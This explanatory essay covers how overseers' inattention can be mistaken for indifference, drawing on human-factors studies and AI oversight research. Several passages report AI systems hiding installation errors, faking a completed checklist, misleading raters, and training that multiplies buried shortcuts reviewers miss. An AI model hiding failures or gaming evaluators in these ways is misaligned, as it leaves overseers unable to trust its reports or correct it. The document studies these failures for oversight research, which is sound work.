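Radiologists searching for one disease can miss signs of another that matter to the diagnosis. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan, Auffermann and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists to check chest scans for lung cancer. The final scan also showed a 9.1-centimetre breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two-thirds of the radiologists failed to report the mass, and 30 per cent failed to report the lymph nodes. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3 per cent missed the mass and 10 per cent the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists were no less likely to miss these abnormalities.

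These radiologists surely cared about breast cancer, but they did not mention it because they had been looking for something else. A single silence would raise the robot's belief that overseers are indifferent from 70 to 78 per cent if they were as inattentive as the first group, and to 99 per cent if they were as attentive as the second.

An overseer's attention also varies with the feature and the task. In a study that Hults and colleagues describe, surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation. Of those who also had to count the movements of two instruments, 8 per cent noticed a stray swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47 per cent of those who only watched. About 90 per cent of both groups noticed a suture in the centre. A robot would therefore need a separate estimate of a for each feature and each task.

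Hults and colleagues caution that many of these studies do not separate inattentional blindness from other lapses. In several, more than one unexpected object appeared, so noticing one might have prompted people to look for others. The distinction matters for preventing lapses, because extra training may help people find rare problems they expect but not unexpected ones. It matters less for a robot interpreting silence, since every kind of lapse produces the same silence.

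### What choices reveal about attention

Economists have studied when a person's choices can separate preference from inattention. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that people pick the best of the options they notice. On its own, this assumption is too weak to reveal anything, because a person might have chosen an option only because they overlooked all the others. The paper therefore adds a condition, which is that withdrawing an option the person had not noticed does not change which options they notice:

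Γ(S without y) = Γ(S) whenever y is not in Γ(S)

Here S is the set of available options, and Γ(S) is the set of options the person notices. The condition holds for someone who reads only the first page of search results, for example.

Suppose a person chooses x, but chooses something else when y is no longer available. They must have noticed y, because removing an unnoticed option would not have changed their choice. They therefore picked x while aware of y, so they prefer x to y.

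In the paper's example, a shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, and that aisle has room for two products. The shopper likes t best, then x, then z, then y. The shop always puts y and z in the first aisle if it has them. It can't put x in the same aisle as y because both come in big boxes. It puts t in the first aisle only if space remains.

| In stock | In the first aisle | The shopper buys |
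|---|---|---|
| t, x, y, z | y, z | z |
| t, x, z | x, z | x |
| t, x | t, x | t |
| x, y | y | y |

This shopper never buys x when y is in stock, and buys y when only those two are available. Withdrawing y changes the choice from z to x, so the shopper prefers z to y. Withdrawing z then changes the choice from x to t, so the shopper prefers x to z. The shopper therefore prefers x to y and must have overlooked x when buying y. An observer who assumed full attention would wrongly conclude that the shopper prefers y to x.

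Masatlioglu and Nakajima point out in *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention* that the test often leaves preferences unresolved. In this example, it never shows that the shopper likes t best, because whenever the shopper buys t, withdrawing another product doesn't change the choice. The test reveals nothing about the preferences of someone whose choices are perfectly consistent, because that person might have considered every option or noticed only the one they chose.

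A developer could adapt the test to features by removing a security flaw from one of two programs and asking a rater to compare them again. If the rater's choice changes, they probably noticed the flaw and minded it. If the choice stays the same, the test can't show that the rater is indifferent to the flaw, because they may have missed it or may mind it less than some other difference between the programs.

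The model's main condition may also fail for long answers. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention a different model in which people notice more of the products on a shelf when there are fewer of them. Similarly, deleting a paragraph that a rater had skipped might change their choice by giving them time to notice an error elsewhere. A changed choice need not involve inattention at all, since *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice can produce behaviour that fits the first model.

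### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes raters can't notice a feature however carefully they look, because the system's work happens out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what a system learns from such feedback. In their model, a person sees part of a run, forms beliefs about what happened, and rates the run by its average value under those beliefs:

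apparent reward = Σ P(the person thinks s happened, given what they saw) × true reward of s

The sum covers every run s that the person considers possible. Standard training assumes that people see everything, so it treats the apparent reward as the true reward. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons, if a given run always looks the same to the person, training favours the policy with the highest apparent reward.

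In one of the paper's examples, an agent can try to install software, and the person reads a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. When the log doesn't mention the software, the person assigns probability h to a hidden failure.

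| What the agent does | True average | Apparent average if h is 0.1 | Apparent average if h is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.5 | −4 |

If the person is too trusting, which with these numbers means h is below 0.4, training favours hiding errors. The person cares more about hidden failures than visible ones, but their ratings reward the agent for hiding failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes people overestimate its reward.

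A more suspicious overseer can cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious person assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to print a long log that the person would rather not read. The paper calls this overjustification: the agent sacrifices true reward to stop people underestimating it. Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The paper proves that the policy that looks best must then involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

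A system could try to correct for what people can't see. But Lang and colleagues prove that even if it knows exactly what the person would believe after reading each log, some reward functions can still be impossible to tell apart. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the person thinks both kinds of success are equally likely, their ratings show only that the two are worth 6 points on average. Values of 0 for an ordinary success and 12 for one with errors switched off would fit the ratings just as well, and would again favour hiding errors.

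The researchers tested this correction with simulated people whose beliefs the system knew. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four settings, while the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the right answer.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

Nobody forms a belief about every detail of what an AI system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge by a limited set of features. The true score is a weighted sum of the features that are present, and the person's rating uses the same weights but sums the features they believe are present.

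In one of their examples, a person evaluates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one. The weights and ratings in the next table are invented. The person weights a security flaw at −10, a syntax error at −3, simplicity at +1 and validity at +4.

| Code | Security flaw | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
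| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 1, but the person misses it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose a system can detect the flaw in D and assumes that the person saw it too. It infers the other three weights from A, B and C. Under those weights, D's validity alone is worth 4 points, which is exactly the rating D received, so the system gives the flaw a weight of zero. This inferred indifference is false, but the ratings don't reveal the error because the weights fit all of them perfectly.

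A system that knows the person missed the flaw can't tell from the ratings how much the person cares about security flaws. As far as the person knew, none of the four pieces had one, so any weight for flaws fits the ratings, including a positive one. Lang and Forré point out that a system could therefore end up rewarding flaws. Modelling the person's beliefs keeps the system from confidently mistaking inattention for indifference, but it doesn't determine how the system should act while the weight is uncertain.

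The question can be answered if the person notices the flaw in another piece. Suppose a fifth piece has the same features as D, but the person spots the flaw and rates the piece −6. The system that knows what the person noticed can now work out the correct weight of −10. The system that assumes full attention has two ratings, 4 and −6, for code it treats as identical. It averages the two and gives the flaw a weight of −5, just as a system learning from shoppers would underestimate how much they mind a tax.

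Knowing what a person is indifferent to can also make up for things they can't see. Lang and Forré show this with a robot hand on a two-by-two grid. The hand should press a button when it is in the button's square. The evaluator looks from below, so they can see when the hand presses and which columns the hand and button are in, but not which rows.

Suppose one of the system's candidate reward functions adds a point for pressing the button when the hand is directly above it and subtracts a point for pressing when the hand is directly below. The evaluator can't tell the two positions apart and considers them equally likely, so the changes cancel and no rating can rule this function out.

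If the system knows that the evaluator doesn't care about rotations or reflections of the scene, the two positions must have the same value and this function is impossible. The system then has only three values to learn, for pressing when the hand is diagonally opposite the button, next to it, or in the same square. Every run starts with the hand diagonally opposite, so if the hand presses at once, the system learns the diagonal value from the rating. After one move that leaves the hand in a different column from the button, the hand may be diagonal or adjacent, so the system can subtract what it already knows to find the adjacent value. It can then find the last value from a run that ends with the hand and button in the same column. This works because the system also knows that only presses can earn a reward.

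However, the system has to be right about the indifference. If the evaluator gave +1 to pressing from above and −1 to pressing from below, their ratings for the ambiguous view would average zero. A system that wrongly assumed the evaluator rated the two equally would then wrongly conclude that the evaluator didn't care about either one.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but they prove that a broader model can be enough if it can represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations, perhaps by prompting the AI model to think like a typical evaluator. They have not tested this idea, and they say its most speculative part is getting the AI model to overlook what a person would overlook.

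### Why training makes the error worse

If raters miss a flaw at random, their mistake affects the answers they happen to be rating, but training can then make such flaws much more common. The clearest cases involve systems that learned to look successful. In a 2017 example that Lang and Forré describe, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball it was supposed to grasp, because it looked like a grasp. A 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues found a language model altering a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete. The same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that language models trained on human feedback could lead people with limited time or expertise to overrate their answers to questions and programming tasks.

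An invented example shows how training produces this effect. A coding model takes a risky shortcut in 2 per cent of its answers. Half of these shortcuts are visible, and raters notice them 90 per cent of the time. The other half are buried, and raters notice them 1 per cent of the time. Raters give 2 points for the extra speed a shortcut adds to the program, but take off 5 if they notice the shortcut. On average, a visible shortcut therefore loses 2.5 points and a buried one gains 1.95.

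Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score / β), as in the formula for the ideal result of training. With β at 0.5, the outcome is as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a visible shortcut | 1% | Less than 0.01% |
| Answers with a buried shortcut | 1% | 34% |
| Answers to which raters object | 0.91% | 0.34% |
| Chance that raters notice a shortcut | 46% | 1% |

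Shortcuts become about 17 times as common, while objections fall by almost two-thirds. A developer who tracked only objections would think the model had improved. This requires no intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

Training favours an unnoticed flaw only if the flaw helps with something raters do notice. If buried shortcuts didn't affect a program's speed, training would make them slightly less common, because raters would penalise the 1 per cent they noticed. But many flaws bring a visible benefit. Skipping a check saves time, and leaving out a doubt makes an answer sound more confident. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes depends on a similar trade-off.

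Raters could in principle adjust for what they don't see. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational person who knew exactly how the agent behaved would give accurate feedback on average, even without seeing what it did. In the installation example, someone who knew that the agent always hides errors would treat an empty log as a failure. Real raters don't know that well how a new model behaves, and the beer drinkers' response to sales tax suggests that experience alone may not correct inattention.

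A developer also can't rely on a measurement of raters' attention taken before training. In the coding example, raters noticed 46 per cent of shortcuts at first but only 1 per cent after training. If a developer was 70 per cent confident that a rater was indifferent to shortcuts, and the rater then didn't object to ten of them, using the old rate would raise that confidence to 99.9 per cent. Using the new rate would raise it only to 72 per cent, which is the correct figure.

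## Checking an inferred indifference before acting on it

A robot that infers its overseer doesn't mind a change has to decide whether its belief is strong enough to act on and whether checking is worth the trouble.

### How sure the robot should be

The household robot that divides ten hours a week between cooking and the garden faces this choice. Moving from 5 hours of each to 9.9 hours of cooking gains 0.68 if the owner is indifferent to the garden and loses 3.23 if not. If p is the probability of indifference, the move is worthwhile on average when

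p × 0.68 > (1 − p) × 3.23

This requires p to exceed 3.23 / (3.23 + 0.68), or about 0.83. The beliefs calculated earlier for the carpet would give these results for the garden:

| Belief in indifference | Where it came from | Average result of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | One silence, if owners who care notice 90% of the time | +0.52 |
| 0.74 | One silence, if owners who care notice 20% of the time | −0.34 |
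| 0.80 | Endless silence, if 60% of owners who care never look | −0.10 |

Only the robot with a belief of 0.96 should act. One silence raises a robot's belief from 0.70 to above the threshold only if an owner who cares would notice and object at least 51 per cent of the time.

The threshold falls if the owner can undo the change. Suppose the robot plans to cook more for ten weeks, the garden recovers fully from any neglect, and an owner who cares objects after the first week. The robot then risks a single loss of 3.23 for a gain of 6.8 over the ten weeks, and the threshold drops to 0.32. It drops less if the owner may not notice. If an owner who cares has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each week, the neglect lasts 4.5 weeks on average and the threshold is 0.68, so a belief of 0.74 would be enough. The robot with a belief of 0.80 should still hold back, because its threshold remains 0.83.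 Any owner who cares but has stayed silent this long never looks, and so would not stop the neglect.

Being able to ask makes an even larger difference. If asking lowers the robot's payoff by 0.05 and always gets a true answer, it is better than either doing nothing or acting immediately when the belief is between 0.07 and 0.98, as it is for all three robots in the table. A smaller penalty for asking widens this range at both ends, so the robot should ask the owner about changes it is less sure of, and needs a stronger belief before it acts without asking.

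Real answers are less reliable. People in the *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* study recognised a relevant feature only 79 per cent of the time when asked about it directly. At that rate, if indifferent owners always say they don't mind, that answer would raise the probability that an owner is indifferent from 0.74 to 0.93, but from 0.50 to only about 0.83.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checks drafts against company accounts. Looking up one line takes 3 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contain an error. A single lookup caught 32 per cent of planted errors, so one lookup saves time on average when the error rate exceeds about 1.6 per cent. When 30 per cent of drafts contained errors but the model's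 instructions wrongly put the rate at 3 per cent, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. A robot that overestimates its overseer's attention could skip useful checks in the same way.

### Ways to check

| Check | What it needs | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point the feature out and ask again | A robot or person that has noticed the feature | A changed answer suggests that the overseer had missed it | Highlighting may create a concern |
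| Show two options that differ only in the feature | A way to change that feature alone | A consistent preference rules out indifference | The overseer may miss a small difference |
| Plant changes that the overseer certainly minds | Examples whose importance is already settled | How often the overseer notices such changes | Plants may be easier to spot than real problems |
| Have an AI critic list what changed | A record of the situation before and after | Features nobody had thought to ask about | The critic may miss changes or invent them |

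If an overseer changes their answer after the robot points out a stain, the first answer is still useful. As Lang and Forré propose, the robot can treat it as a judgement of the clean carpet the overseer thought they saw, and the second as a judgement of the stained one.

Showing the overseer a pair avoids telling them what to think about, but they may call it a tie because they missed the difference. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) found that people notice AI-made edits to photographs in two separate stages. The size of the edited area affects whether they look at it, and the edit's plausibility affects whether they recognise it as fake. A larger stain might therefore draw an overseer's eye without helping them realise that it is coffee and not part of the pattern. If the overseer calls a tie, the robot can name the difference and ask again. It may also need the small-improvement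 test to rule out indecision.

### Measuring how often overseers notice

Researchers often check whether participants are paying attention at all. In *SCOOTER* (2025), people rate how likely images are to have been modified, and the researchers mark anyone who fails two of six check items as inattentive. This identifies people who are clicking at random, but someone could pass all six checks and still never look at a carpet. To learn whether silence about stains reflects indifference, a developer needs to plant stains and check whether people notice them.

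Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a test of this kind with 36 people who used an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the automatic checks. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The participants had a list of requirements and knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 per cent of the other cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

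If overseers who cared objected at that rate, 39 per cent, one silence would raise a belief in their indifference from 0.70 only to 0.79. But this average can mislead, because the share of defects fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, and from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers. Estimates of attention therefore have to differ by overseer as well as by feature and task.

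Attention may also change from one task to the next. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that alertness fades so quickly.

An unfixed defect doesn't always mean the person missed it. In four cases, participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Others may have put in little effort because, as one participant said, the tasks felt low stakes. A planted change accurately measures what an overseer notices only if the overseer has a reason to care about the change and an easy way to object.

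Airports test baggage screeners every day with planted threats, using software that adds X-ray images of guns and bombs to passengers' luggage. Screeners who miss too many must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one airport caught 88 per cent of these plants, but 34 per cent of the plants looked physically wrong or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. These figures come from different tests, but they show that it would be risky to assume screeners catch 88 per cent of real threats.

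Planting can also change the attention it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Adding displays that always contained a T, and giving feedback after them, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added displays. Planting coffee stains might likewise teach an overseer to look for coffee stains but reveal little about whether they would notice a scratched table.

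People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. A developer who plants many flaws will therefore probably overestimate how often overseers notice rare ones. If the planted flaws suggest a rate of 80 per cent but the true rate is 20, the robot will raise its belief from 0.70 to 0.92 after one silence, instead of to 0.74. It would then disregard a garden that it should leave undisturbed.

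*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws to measure how well AI companies review their own agents' work. A company would insert flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, and report the share that neither its AI monitors nor its staff caught. That share would include flaws that staff missed because the monitors never passed them on, which a test of the staff alone would leave out.

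### AI critics

A critic can help an overseer notice things, but it can also influence their judgement. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having people judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. On the 280 sentences an AI fact-checker was least sure about, people working alone were right 69.3 per cent of the time. With the fact-checker's search results and quotations from its sources, they were right 73.3 per cent of the time. Also showing them its reasoning and verdict gave no significant improvement over working alone, because people tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong.

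This suggests that a critic checking an inferred indifference should report that there is a coffee stain beside the door and let the overseer decide whether it matters. The help may not last, since after the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the fullest display, which included the fact-checker's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Clearer displays do not necessarily improve accuracy either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier round, one participant noticed an error and thought it was acceptable. A record of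 uncorrected errors would not have distinguished this person from participants who missed an error.

Critics can find many errors by themselves. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial tools review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is a serious gap for a critic meant to catch what overseers miss, since a missing safety check is also an omission. The systems in the study had only the altered papers, but when a coding agent edits files, an ordinary comparison program can list every deleted line, and the critic then only has to explain what the deletions do.

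The best system in Litvak's test also made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many were correct. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers checked 316 problems that an AI system had reported in published papers and confirmed 83 per cent of them. The system found only 60 per cent of 90 errors that the researchers had planted. A critic's failure to mention a change therefore does not prove that nothing changed.

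### Can highlighting create a concern?

An overseer who has never thought about drips on the carpet may start to object to them because a robot mentioned them. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a research paper using an AI model's critique gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique's choice of issues may have made the ratings more similar, although four ratings are too few to establish that. The AI model also gave its own critique an 8 and found no faults in it, so asking a critic to check itself for bias may not help.

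Critics can also draw attention to things that don't matter or aren't there. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared how well people and AI models find faults in software screens. False alarms made up 17 to 18 per cent of the models' reports, compared with 0 to 14 per cent of the human inspectors'. The models overemphasised details such as label alignment and shades of colour, and were usually wrong about them.

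A developer can estimate the effect of highlighting by also pointing out changes that should make no difference, such as a cup whose handle faces the other way. If 30 per cent of overseers object to the drips and 20 per cent object to the cup, highlighting alone could explain most of the objections to the drips. The robot can also ask again a week later without pointing out the drips, and an overseer who still mentions the carpet probably does mind them.

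A concern that appears only after highlighting can still be genuine, because people often have no opinion about something until they consider it. In the garden example, giving way to an unfounded concern leads to a loss of 0.68, while dismissing a genuine one leads to a loss of 3.23. The robot should therefore respect a new objection unless it is more than 83 per cent sure that the owner doesn't really mind.

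### Features the designer never had in mind

Nobody can ask about a feature that they haven't thought of. Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, is meant for this situation. Alice's robot treats the reward function she wrote as evidence about what she wants, but only in the places she was considering when she wrote it:

P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ e^(β × average true score of the behaviour that the stated weights produce in those places)

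β is a measure of how good a designer Alice is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from the stated weights to the true ones. The true weight on lava makes no difference to the right-hand side, because the places she had in mind contained none. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay exactly as they were before it read her reward function.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose it can cross some lava in 4 minutes or go around in 10, losing a point per minute, and considers weights of −20, 0 and +20 for lava equally likely. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises its average score takes the faster route across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst case. Crossing could score as low as −24, while going around always scores −10, so the robot goes around.

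The same caution costs the robot something if the unfamiliar ground turns out to be harmless or valuable:

| What the new ground is | Score for crossing | Score for going around | Effect of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava (−20) | −24 | −10 | Saves 14 points |
| Red clay (0) | −4 | −10 | Loses 6 points |
| Gold (+20) | 16 | −10 | Loses 26 points |

The paper acknowledges this cost, noting that the robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

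In simulated tests of the method, Alice's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the robot's new map was 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate feature for each kind of ground. It also avoided lava in a harder version, where it received 50 raw sensor readings with no label for lava and Alice's reward function used those readings directly. It did worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the program could classify lava as the target.

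Inverse reward design does not protect against the designer's inattention. It assumes that Alice's reward function produces roughly the behaviour she wants in the places she considered. If her test lawn had a flower bed and she never noticed the robot driving over it, the robot would take her reward function as evidence that she doesn't mind. The paper leaves systematic mistakes of this kind to later work.

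One might also object that lava-loving and lava-hating designers are not equally common. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes a related objection to the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Current AI agents, it notes, turn down invitations to steal that are unlike any in their training. This objection concerns what agents learn, not what designers want, so it doesn't refute inverse reward design. But it suggests giving the robot some initial knowledge of what people usually like. A robot that already knew people value gold would rule out a large penalty for gold.

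### What followed inverse reward design

Later methods ask the designer for more evidence. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice forgets to penalise overnight flights because her flight-booking program never wrongly picks one in her tests. The program then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book a 6-dollar overnight flight and another that would book an 8-dollar daytime flight. She chooses the second, which reveals a preference that her original reward function did not. In simulations, as few as five answers to small questions like this led to better choices in new situations than the original method did.

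He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, look for situations in which the robot would learn the most about the true reward function from a designer's answer. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution used the method to design reward functions for a simulated car. The resulting cars committed fewer violations, such as collisions, than cars whose reward functions the experts designed using random or crowded roads. The most revealing situations were not always the most crowded, and in one the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. The method can only show designers situations that its simulator can generate, so it works best when these cover everything the car will encounter.

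*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning. More recent methods rely less on the designer's original situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the stated one, and trains the agent to do well in the worst case. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards where both models and people are uncertain. This may not help with inattention, since most people who left defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were confident in their code.

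### Limits on an accepted indifference

Permissions, like ties in preference, can depend on the situation. In one of Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, breaking a vase is a mild side effect on carpet and a severe one on a hard floor. If an owner says the robot may risk breaking a vase in the carpeted sitting room, the robot should ask again before taking the same risk in a tiled hall.

A permission also needs a limit on size. These are the beliefs that would justify moving the household robot away from 5 hours of each task:

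| Hours of cooking and gardening | Belief in indifference needed |
|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.18 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.49 |
| 9.9 and 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 9.999 and 0.001 | 0.92 |

A robot that can choose any division does best on average by cooking for 10 / (2 − p) hours, which is 7.9 hours with a belief of 0.74. Even with a belief of 0.96, the robot should give the garden about 23 minutes a week.

Finally, people change their minds. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result often shifted while the agent was still working. If an indifferent owner has a 2 per cent chance each week of starting to care about the garden, the robot's belief that the owner is indifferent falls from 0.96 to below 0.83 after eight weeks, and the robot should ask again before continuing to neglect the garden. The robot could store an expiry date and other limits with each permission. For example,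 it might record that the owner doesn't mind a few drips of coffee on the hall carpet until the cleaners come on Friday.
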